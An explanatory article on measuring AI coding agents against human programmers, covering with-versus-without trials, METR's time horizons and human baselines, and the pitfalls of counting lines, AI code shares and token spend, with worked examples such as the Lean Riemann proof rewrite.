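# Comparing AI coding agents with human programmers: fair measures of output and speed

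## Two comparisons and the path from code to software

An AI coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little or no human help. One of the first widely used AI programming tools, Copilot, only suggested the next lines while a programmer typed. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, launched it in June 2022. In early 2025 tools appeared that could take a written request, search through an existing program, edit several of its files and run tests while the programmer watched. In May 2025 GitHub added an agent that works unattended (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026). A programmer assigns it a task and later receives a proposed change to review.

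The question of how AI coding agents compare with human programmers in output and speed can mean two things. The agent-versus-human comparison tests whether an agent working alone can do what a person does alone, and it gives a success rate and a time for each side. The with-versus-without comparison tests whether a person who uses AI gets more done than the same person would without it. Researchers often describe its result as "uplift".

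The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to fix a certain kind of bug, and an agent needs 10 minutes but gets the fix right only half the time. When it succeeds, the agent is six times as fast as the programmer. Now suppose she uses the agent, spending 10 minutes writing instructions, 10 minutes waiting and 15 minutes checking the result. Half the time she accepts the fix and is done after 35 minutes. The other half she discards it and does the job herself, which brings the total to 95 minutes. Her average is 65 minutes, five minutes longer than working without the agent.

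With these numbers, the agent has to succeed about 58% of the time for her to break even, and at 90% her average falls to 41 minutes. If she spends the 10 minutes of waiting on other useful work, the average job still takes 65 minutes of clock time (the time from the start of a task to its end, whoever or whatever is working) but only 55 minutes of human working time (the hours a person spends, including instructing, checking and correcting the AI). Measured by working time, she comes out slightly ahead with the same agent.

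In early 2025, AI agents seemed capable of substantial work on some of the same projects where experienced programmers were slower with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read and propose changes to) that they already knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and the programmers took 19% longer when it was allowed. The researchers also had preliminary evidence that agents running on the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model with no human help could often build the core of what was wanted on several of these projects. Those agents tended to leave out documentation and tests and to break the projects'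 style rules, so a person would still have had to do more work before the code was acceptable. The tools are long out of date, and the 19% figure is weak evidence about current agents.

### What a benchmark can tell

Most claims comparing agents with humans rely on a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a set of test data and a metric that turns performance into a score, which a community of researchers uses as a shared framework for comparing models. For coding agents, the test data are usually tasks with an automatic check, and the score is the share of tasks the agent gets right.

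In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper, has to get the code running, and then answers questions about the results. It is a good case because the same group of researchers has also run a with-versus-without experiment on the same kind of work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark and ran 20 combinations of model and scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, on its 39 tasks. The best agent solved all 39, and the next four each solved 38. One model, GPT-5.4 at a medium reasoning setting, scored 94.9% in one scaffold and 51.3% in another. A benchmark score therefore measures the whole agent, not the model alone.

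How much such an agent helps a person has to be measured separately, because it can't be worked out from a score of 97% or 100%. Nadgir and colleagues had five people reproduce results from 20 other papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. They estimate that the sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long. That is probably too low, since five of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. The experiment was small, and all five participants were co-authors of the paper. It measured time but not correctness, because there were no verified answers to check the results against.

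To compare an agent with people, researchers need both the agent's benchmark score and a human baseline, which is the measured performance of human programmers on the same tasks. METR's time horizon is the leading measure that uses such a baseline. METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt the test tasks and records their time and success. Baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses the times of their successful attempts to set the length of each task. The time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that an AI will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

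This result compares agents with humans. People often read it as a forecast of how much faster programmers will work, but METR (2026) warned against that reading in a note on the measure's limits. AIs that solve a task are usually much faster than people, but calculating the speedup for programmers would also require the time a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. A benchmark run does not record these times, which appear in the bug-fixing example above.

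Some researchers want evaluations in which people and AI solve tasks together, instead of comparisons between them. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue for these "centaur evaluations" in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues go further in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, arguing that testing AI alone steers developers towards replacing people. The *CentaurEval* benchmark consists of coding problems designed to need both a person and an AI. Models alone passed 0.67% of the time and people alone 18.89%. Because the designers chose problems with that property, the results show that such tasks exist but not how common they are in ordinary work.

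The argument for joint testing is strong wherever a person will check the code. If a company plans to hand over a whole class of tasks without checking any of the results, the agent-versus-human comparison is still the right one.

### From a line of code to software in use

Either comparison needs something to count, and there are many candidates because code passes through several stages before anyone uses it. The work usually starts from an issue, a short description of a bug or a feature that someone wants. A programmer makes a branch, a separate copy of the codebase (all the project's code), and adds, changes or deletes lines there. From time to time she records a group of related changes as a commit, with a brief description. The team can reverse any commit later.

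When the work on the issue is ready, she opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes submitted for review. Another programmer reads and tests them for correctness, performance and style, and may ask for corrections. If the project accepts the change, it merges it into the main codebase. Becker and colleagues note that some contributors review in depth while others merge without any review. Later, the team packages the codebase as a release, with a version number and a list of changes. People may then download and use the software.

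Researchers can measure at any point on this path. Demirer and colleagues counted lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases for the same programmers, then used app store data on downloads and ratings. Becker and colleagues instead timed tasks, including the work programmers did after review. Early measures stay close to the agent's own contribution but include code that nobody keeps. Later ones are closer to what users care about, though they also reflect the influence of reviewers, managers and the market. The choice of measure can change the result a good deal. Demirer and colleagues found smaller gains in releases than in code and commits.

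The tools also differ in how far along the path they go. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, autocomplete only helps a person write lines faster, which they call augmentation. A supervised agent writes lines and whole files itself, but a person has to review them before they are useful, so this is partial automation. An unattended agent can take the work as far as a pull request. No tool in the model takes over the last steps, assembling projects and putting out releases.

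A researcher can compare an agent's pull requests directly with a person's. But the number of merged pull requests also depends on the people who review them, and the number of releases depends on still more people. The later a researcher measures on the path from code to released software, the more the comparison is between what people achieve with AI and what they achieve without it.

### Percentages and speedups

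Researchers report results in several forms that look alike but mean different things. The results are easiest to compare when converted to a speedup, which is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time the same work takes with AI. A speedup of 2x means the work took half the time with AI, and anything below 1x means AI made it slower.

Many studies report the percentage change in time instead. Becker and colleagues define it as

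S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that −50% means half the time and +100% means twice the time. To turn S into a speedup, add 1 and divide the result into 1. A rise in output converts differently. If people produce 180% more in the same hours, they produce the original amount plus 1.8 times that amount, which makes 2.8x.

| Reported result | Calculation | Ratio |
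|---|---|---|
| 19% more time | 1 ÷ 1.19 | 0.84x |
| 18% less time | 1 ÷ 0.82 | 1.22x |
| 50% less time | 1 ÷ 0.50 | 2x |
| 88% less time | 1 ÷ 0.12 | about 8x |
| 180% more output in the same time | 1 + 1.80 | 2.8x |

The wording of published results can mislead. Becker and colleagues call negative values of S "speedup" and admit in a footnote that this is "a mild abuse of language", because speedup properly refers to a rate. Reporting on a later trial, METR (2026) gave "a speedup of -18%" for programmers who had also taken part in the original one. A reader could easily take the minus sign for a slowdown, but the figure means 18% less time, or 1.22x. Its confidence interval, from −38% to +9%, corresponds to about 1.6x down to 0.92x. METR considers the estimate unreliable, mainly because programmers who did not want to work without AI stayed out of the trial. "55% faster" is also ambiguous,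 since it means 1.55x if the speed rose by 55% and 2.2x if the time fell by 55%.

Large percentage cuts in time need care because the speedup ratio climbs steeply as the time approaches zero. A cut of 85% is a 6.7x speedup and a cut of 90% is 10x, so an error of five points can change the reported speedup by half. The same error would hardly matter around 20%.

Averaging the speedups of individual tasks can also mislead. Suppose two tasks each take 60 minutes without AI, but with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 120. The speedups are 2x and 0.5x, which average to 1.25x, even though the total time rose from 120 minutes to 150. Dividing the total time without AI by the total time with AI gives 0.8x, which reflects the slowdown.

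A speedup on some tasks also overstates the speedup on the whole job. If a programmer does four hours of a 40-hour week eight times as fast, those four hours shrink to 30 minutes and the week to 36.5 hours, an overall speedup of only 1.1x. This problem arose when METR (2026) analyzed session transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The analyst treated those figures as a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

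Finally, 2.8 times as many commits means a 2.8-fold speedup only if the hours worked stayed the same and the commits stayed about as large and as useful as before.

### The order of the choices

A fair comparison involves five choices, and it helps to make them in order because each one narrows the next.

A comparison has to start with a unit of output, such as a line of code, a merged pull request or a release people download. The unit determines the kind of task being compared and the point on the path from code to software at which counting stops. Until we choose it, we can't tell which people do comparable work.

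The choice of human baseline also affects the comparison. Becker and colleagues chose programmers with an average of five years on the project, while METR's baseliners start each task with no prior experience of it. METR therefore thinks its task times are probably longer than an expert with the usual background knowledge would need. The same agent will look better against METR's baseliners than against programmers who know the project well.

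Clock time and human working time were easy to separate in the bug-fixing example, but this is much harder in practice. Some programmers in METR's later trial found it difficult to report their hours because they worked on an unrelated task while the agent was running.

The measured time depends on what counts as finished. Code that passes its tests can still need hours of work before a reviewer approves it, as the agents that skipped documentation and tests in early 2025 suggest. An agent that stops when the tests pass will therefore seem faster than a person who has to satisfy a reviewer.

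The last question is what would have happened without AI. Researchers can answer it in an experiment by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. Outside an experiment, people have to guess, and their guess depends on which tasks they have in mind. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Its example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project.

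## What a count of lines measures

Companies that want to show how much code their AI agents produce often count lines, because version-control software (which records every change to a project) already provides the number. The total depends on several counting decisions that are rarely published with it, so two people can honestly count the same work and get totals more than twenty times apart.

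### One small change and its many totals

A physical line is a line of text in a file. Many counting tools skip blank lines and comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers. A logical line is one complete instruction, however many physical lines it takes up. A programmer who spreads one instruction over five lines to make it readable adds five physical lines but only one logical line.

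A line count also depends on when the lines are counted. Lines written include everything the agent produced, even discarded drafts. Lines added are those in a proposed change, and net lines are lines added minus lines deleted. Merged lines have reached the main codebase, and surviving lines are still there after a chosen period. Version-control software usually treats an edited line as one deletion plus one addition, so correcting a misspelt name on 100 lines counts as 100 lines added and a net change of zero.

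Whoever counts the lines also has to choose which files to include. Besides the product itself, a change may contain tests, code copied from elsewhere, scripts that will be run only once, and files that a conventional tool generates and nobody reads.

Suppose an online shop wants to show delivery costs in the customer's currency, and a programmer gives the job to an agent. The agent writes 150 lines that fail, then starts again. The version it submits has 60 lines of new product code, 80 lines of tests, 50 lines copied from another part of the project and a generated file of 400 lines. It also deletes 90 lines of old code. Separately, the agent writes a 30-line script to convert stored prices, and the programmer runs the script once and throws it away. The reviewer has the agent remove the copied lines and use the originals. Six months later, the team has rewritten 20 lines of the product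 code and no longer stores the generated file, since a tool can recreate it.

| Count | Lines |
|---|---|
| Everything written, including the failed attempt, the script and the generated file | 770 |
| Added in the pull request | 590 |
| Net change in the pull request | 500 |
| Added at merge | 540 |
| Added at merge, without the generated file | 140 |
| Still in the codebase six months later | 120 |
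| New product code at merge, without tests | 60 |
| The same product code in logical lines | 35 |

All eight totals are correct, but comparing totals from different rows is misleading. An agent's log keeps every draft, while a person's drafts are usually lost before anyone can count them. If a programmer did this job by hand and merged the same 140 lines of code and tests, comparing the agent's written lines with her merged lines would make the agent's output look five and a half times as large as hers.

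A programmer or AI agent can write many lines of code and have none of them merged. The Next Web reported in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that Anthropic's AI, Claude, had produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. By line count, this was one of the largest bodies of formal mathematics ever produced, but none of it can currently enter Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, one of Mathlib's maintainers, explained that the library does not accept reviews by AI and that human reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-generated code, most of which is poor. Mathlib already had about 3,000 open pull requests.

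### From cost model to productivity measure

Managers had a sensible reason to count lines, which was to predict what a program would cost. The best-known cost model is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 and fitted to 63 past projects. Its simplest version, for small teams doing a familiar kind of work, is

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

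By Boehm's estimate, a program of 10,000 lines takes about 27 person-months and one of 20,000 lines takes about 56, slightly more than double, because larger projects need more coordination. He counted only the lines delivered to the customer and left out comments.

This formula treats a line as a cost. Problems began when managers judged programmers by lines per month, which treated the same lines as an achievement. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova et al., 2026) recounts that lines became a productivity measure because they were easy to count. Critics have long objected that the measure penalises expressive languages and encourages padding. The paper cites critics going back to 1979, when Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed scoring programs by what they do for users, such as the inputs they accept and the reports they produce.

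In a made-up example, a program takes 10,000 lines in a low-level language, where each instruction does very little, and 2,500 lines in a more expressive one. Writing the code takes ten months in the low-level language and two and a half in the expressive one, and design and documentation take another five months in either. The team using the expressive language finishes in seven and a half months and the other team in fifteen. But the faster team produces about 330 lines a month and the slower one about 670, so counting lines per month wrongly ranks the slower team as more productive.

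A programmer whose bonus depends on lines of code can pad the count by writing out a calculation five times where one shared function would do. Good work can also lower the count. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* gives the example of replacing 2,000 lines of tangled logic with 200 clean ones, which counts as an output of minus 1,800 net lines.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, lines stayed in use anyway because program size tracked effort closely enough to support cost models. This makes sense for code typed by people, since someone had to decide what each line should do, type it, and find out why it didn't work. Within one team and one language, the effort per line probably averaged out to a fairly steady amount over thousands of lines. Padding was also limited, because it took the programmer's time.

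### When an agent writes the lines

An agent weakens both of those restraints. It can write a thousand extra lines in a few minutes for little money, and the person in charge may not have read any of them. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations, most of them large technology companies. One, with more than 16 years in the industry, had written no code by hand for six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. COCOMO's formula would estimate the effort for that many lines at about 300 person-months.

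The interviewees still put in effort, but on work that has little to do with the number of lines produced. One said that writing code was effortless and that the effort now went into reviewing it. Another recalled that a week's commits used to be a few hundred lines and said they might now be 10,000 or 20,000. "There is really no way to read it," this person said, and people had begun to give up.

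The extra lines are also partly due to the way agents write. Interviewees said that agents add conditions to long blocks of code instead of reorganising them, and keep creating helper functions. One interviewee found the same thousand lines in two places, and a function that nothing used. These are a few people's experiences, and the interviewees build such tools for a living, so their own habits may be unusual.

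Larger datasets point the same way, though they mostly predate today's agents. *Vibe Coding*, a review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), cites GitClear's analysis of 153 million changed lines from 2021 to 2024. Over those years, the share of changes that reorganised existing code fell from 25% to under 10%. Duplication rose about fourfold, and churn, the rewriting or deleting of recently added code, nearly doubled. GitClear sells code analysis, and its data can't show that AI caused these changes. But if a growing share of new code repeats old code or is soon rewritten or deleted, a rise in lines added overstates the growth in useful code.

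A large feature still needs more code than a small one, whoever writes it. But we can no longer assume that twice as many lines from the same team means roughly twice as much work, because the team may have switched to a tool that writes wordier code.

### One theorem in 17 million lines and in 76,000

It's usually hard to tell how much of a program's length was necessary, because two programs are rarely exactly equivalent. Formal proofs are an exception, because a computer can check that two of them prove the same theorem.

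On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, shows 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it.

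Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a rewritten version in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the new version has exactly the same five theorem statements as the original and that the compact edition passed every check.

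Dividing 17 million by 76,000 gives a ratio of roughly 220 for the same result, but the ratio depends on the counting rules. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, puts the compact edition at 76,000 lines of pure code, 95,000 with comments and 113,000 in all. The 17 million seems to include every line, and counting the compact edition the same way gives a ratio of about 150. Sernau's comparison starts from about 15 million lines, which gives a ratio of about 200.

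Little of the first version was dead code, meaning code that nothing else uses. Jay reports that volunteers' automatic tools could remove only about 8% of the lines, and the trimmed version never compiled. Only 6.6% of the original went into the final argument, but the rest built the mathematical tools it needed, and nearly all of it was connected to the result. A count of only the lines in use would therefore still have been about 16 million. The proof shrank because people and Claude rewrote it from top to bottom.

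Boehm's formula gives about 5,700 person-years for the original and about 19 for the compact edition. Boehm never meant the formula for proofs, and neither figure describes the work that anyone did. Net lines are also a poor measure of productivity. Sernau's team spent several days on the rewrite, which counts as about minus 17.3 million lines even though it made the proof far easier to use. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while the compact edition takes one to two hours on an ordinary one.

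Shorter code isn't always better, either. The readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one because its writers wanted people to follow the argument, and it comes with documentation and guides to the structure. The rewrite also began from a finished proof, so its 76,000 lines don't measure the work needed to find one. A 200-fold difference is probably far outside the range of everyday software, but it shows that an AI can produce correct code whose length bears almost no relation to what the problem requires.

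### Shares of code written by AI

Many companies report the share of their code that AI wrote. This percentage depends on the same decisions about lines as a raw count, and also on how the company decides who wrote each line, so it is harder to compare than it looks.

Attributing code to an AI or a human usually relies on one of three kinds of record. Editing tools can log how much text a programmer accepts from the AI and how much she types. Commits can carry a label naming an AI as co-author, and the Linux kernel project now requires a label on AI-assisted contributions. Without logs or labels, a company can ask its staff to estimate the AI's share. Each kind of record has gaps. Logs may miss code pasted in from a separate chat window, people sometimes forget or remove labels, and a label on a commit doesn't show which of its lines came from the AI.

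Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines in a month. An agent wrote 3,000 that nobody edited and 1,500 that a programmer then edited. Autocomplete supplied 1,500, and people typed the remaining 4,000, half of them in commits that also contain agent code and are labelled as the agent's. The AI share is 30% if only unedited agent code counts, 45% with the edited lines, 60% with autocomplete as well, and 80% with every line in a labelled commit. By switching from the narrowest definition to the broadest over a year, the team could report a rise from 30% to 80% without changing how it works.

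That possibility makes Google's figures hard to interpret. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of new code at more than a quarter on an earnings call in late 2024 and at 75% in a keynote in April 2026, with 50% reported in between. Michels and colleagues found no disclosed method behind either the first figure or the last, and they know of no standard way to tag AI-generated lines. They conclude that AI use may have tripled, or that Google may have broadened what it counts as AI-generated. Use almost certainly rose a great deal over those eighteen months, since agents that can write whole changes only appeared during that time, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures.

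Figures from other companies are even harder to compare. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20–30% of the code in some projects. The start-up investor Y Combinator said that AI had written 95% of the code at a quarter of the companies in one intake. A survey of more than 200 technology leaders found that, on average, 61% of code was "generated or assisted" by AI, which could include a file where autocomplete finished one word. Anthropic, which also publishes lines per engineer, has said that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code.

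Even a perfectly measured share wouldn't give a speedup. If people go on typing as many lines as before, the total is

total lines = lines typed by people ÷ (1 − AI share)

and an AI share of 25% makes the total 1.33 times what people type, while a share of 75% makes it 4 times. Going from one to the other would then triple the amount of code. But AI may instead replace typing. If a team merged 10,000 lines a month before and merges 10,000 now, with AI writing 7,500 of them, the share is also 75% and the amount of code hasn't changed. Michels and colleagues therefore treat such figures as measures of displacement, meaning how much typing AI has taken over. Whether the programmers finish sooner depends on what they do with the hours they no longer spend typing.

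### Tokens as a newer measure of volume

Since agents began writing much of the code, some companies have started tracking each engineer's token spend, the number of tokens she runs through AI tools in a week or a month. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and providers charge for them. Agarwal and colleagues list several companies that have treated token spend as a sign of productivity. An employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to be the top user, and Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, but its chief operating officer said there was not yet a link between spending and shipped features.

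To find out what the number measures, Agarwal and colleagues studied 404 engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. They matched five weeks of token records from the summer of 2026 with the same engineers' commits, and they analyzed an anonymous survey of 412 employees. Their main model compares each engineer with herself. In simplified form,

tokens in a week = engineer's usual level × week's effect × commits^d

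where the week's effect absorbs anything that changed for everyone at once, such as the release of a new model. If spending rose in step with output, d would be 1, and a week with twice the commits would use twice the tokens.

The estimated d was 0.26, so a week with twice an engineer's usual commits used only about 20% more tokens. Conversely, a week with twice the usual tokens had about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (at the 90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users (at the 10th). Differences between engineers accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly token use, so token counts mostly reflect people's habits.

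The typical call to an agent sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received, because the agent re-reads the conversation and the relevant files at every step. Text the agent generated was under 1% of the total. A token count therefore mainly measures how much the agent read, and it can rise because a session ran long or because a company switched models. At the same number of commits, weeks on a newly released model used about 45% more tokens.

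Commits are an imperfect measure of output, so a weak link between tokens and commits doesn't mean the tokens were wasted. Engineers can split or combine commits, which would hide some of the relationship. When the researchers corrected for this using lines changed, d rose to 0.48, which still means only about 40% more tokens for twice the output. Agents also do work that never reaches a commit. In 89% of technical staff's evaluations of the two main coding agents, the respondent had used the agent that week for something besides writing code, such as analyzing data or planning. Up to about two fifths of token spending did not vary with the week's commits, and that share could contain useful research, abandoned attempts or both.

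The engineers also chose their own level of spending, so the study can't show what a spending target would do. If the link were causal, doubling an engineer's tokens would raise their commits by about 10% (range 2% to 25%). JetBrains sells AI coding tools, and its engineers may use them in unusual ways, but the pattern matches what Agarwal and colleagues found in vendors' data. In one dataset, the heaviest users merged nearly three times as many pull requests a week as the lightest, at about 300 times the cost per pull request.

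Tokens are a worse measure of output than lines, because lines remain after the work is done and someone can read or delete them. An engineer can double her token count by asking one more question in a long session. Token spend is still a reasonable guide for budgeting. Engineers' rankings by token spend stayed consistent over five weeks, so a manager can use last month's figures to predict who will need the most next month.

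### The case for counting anyway

Despite its flaws, volume is worth counting, partly because the records already exist and cover everyone, so nobody has to fill in a survey. Volume can also show that a team's work has changed long before anyone can measure its value. A 10% rise in lines could come from a new formatting rule, but a many-fold increase means that the team works differently from before.

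Lyu and colleagues describe an organisation whose AI-generated code went from roughly 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, or 180 million a year, a 45-fold rise. The interviewee who gave these figures was sure the AI was doing something but had no way to turn lines into money, and said, "I also don't know what the delta is worth." The organisation relied instead on softer signs that AI was helping, such as earlier completion, lower staff turnover and more free time. The figures come from one person's account, but the rise still seems too large to dismiss as noise. It also seems wrong to call it a 45-fold gain, because the Riemann proof changed length by a larger factor while proving the same theorems.

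The same interviewee compared code volume to "a canary in a coal mine". Managers should look more closely when the number jumps, but they shouldn't judge anyone's performance by it. When Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 people who build software engineering agents, about two thirds rated this use effective. Using volume this way also avoids most of the padding problem, because nobody gains by inflating a number that only prompts a closer look.

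Line counts can also serve their original purpose of predicting costs, since someone has to review and maintain the code an agent writes. When an agent and a human solve the same task, extra lines should therefore count against whoever wrote them unless they make the code clearer or test it better. A company can use the count to predict how much work other people will have to do. If someone using an agent submits 10,000 to 20,000 lines a week and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, reviewing that person's code takes 25 to 50 hours a week. A manager who knows this can hire reviewers, limit the size of changes or decide which code can safely go unread.

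## Choosing and timing the human programmers

Counts of lines, commits and tokens measure what an agent produced, but not whether a person could have done the same job or how long it would have taken. Measuring that requires a human baseline, and the result depends heavily on which programmers researchers choose. A programmer who knows a codebase may fix a problem in half an hour that would take a capable programmer who is new to it three hours. An agent that takes an hour would be slower than the first programmer but faster than the second.

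METR's time horizon is a good case for studying these choices because METR publishes enough of its method and data for outsiders to redo the analysis. Several have, and their results show which parts of the measure depend on the people METR hired.

### From human times to a horizon

In January, METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, each task consists of written instructions, such as "train a classifier", and a program that marks the answer right or wrong. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar problems. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

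METR typically has about four baseliners attempt a task. It recruits professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and asks them to work as quickly as possible.

METR then combines the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean, which multiplies n times together and takes the nth root. If one baseliner finishes in 2 hours and another in 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the arithmetic mean is 5. The geometric mean is twice the faster person's time and half the slower person's, and it gives a single very slow person less influence. METR estimates that arithmetic means would raise its averages by about 25%. Both means are reasonable. A company that pays by the hour and doesn't know which of the two people it will get should budget for 5 hours. The geometric mean better describes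 how long a typical person takes.

Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. The curve, called a logistic curve, gives the probability p that the agent succeeds at a task that takes people a time t:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t ÷ h is 1 and p is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual record of passes and failures most likely. Rearranging the equation gives the task length at which the agent succeeds with any chosen probability p:

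p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an agent with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/0.8 − 1)^(1/0.6), or 12 × 0.25^1.67, which is about 1.2 hours. An agent with the same h but a steeper curve would have very different horizons at success rates other than 50%.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours |
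| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 20% | 121 hours | 48 hours |

The column for β = 0.6 is close to what METR found in March 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. The model's headline figure could therefore be twelve hours or one, depending on the reliability the reader wants. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a smaller gap, with 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The 20% figure of 121 hours is pure extrapolation, since no task in the suite was nearly that long.

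Because a single slope, β, has to fit the whole curve, an agent's results on very easy tasks affect its horizon on hard ones. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people a few minutes, which made the fitted curve shallower and lengthened the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon, the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the changed results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

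An AI's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs by one AI on one task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while the standard fit predicts about 60%. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

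### Hours of human work, not hours of running

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long the tasks take human baseliners, though many people read them as how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually need far less time for the tasks they solve, and two agents with the same horizon could take ten minutes and five hours on the same task.

An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. If it works through 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, METR counts a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people or copies of the agent could split the work. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem, so nobody can start the last step before the earlier ones are done.

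A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a company can hand over any job shorter than 12 hours. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, for instance when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. The formula gives the agent in the table a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but this number is meaningless. METR thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than its whole suite contains, with almost no faulty scoring programs.

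### The November 2026 update

The first horizons, in March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since then. On the January 2026 suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, a little over four months.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The original ones mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that she had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

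On November 20, 2026, METR published a new round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The round added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also added more open-ended work that needs judgment, at which the models are weaker. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the length grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months.

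Tasks this long are expensive to time. If four people attempted each task, 30 tasks of 40 hours would take 4,800 paid hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, and some attempts would fail. METR will probably have to rely on estimates for many of its longest tasks, as it did in January. Human times are therefore least certain for tasks about as long as the newest models can complete.

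### Which people, and under what conditions

The predicted success rate depends only on the ratio t ÷ h, so the agents' measured horizons depend on how fast the baseliners are. If every baseliner had taken twice as long, every t would double, and the same curve would fit the data with every h doubled, even though the agents had done nothing differently. If METR replaced its baseliners with people who are twice as fast at everything, a 12-hour horizon would become a 6-hour one.

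METR describes its baseliners as skilled professionals but says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, so using their times would give shorter horizons. METR doesn't say how much shorter, but it thinks that different conventions about baselines could change horizons by more than 1.25x.

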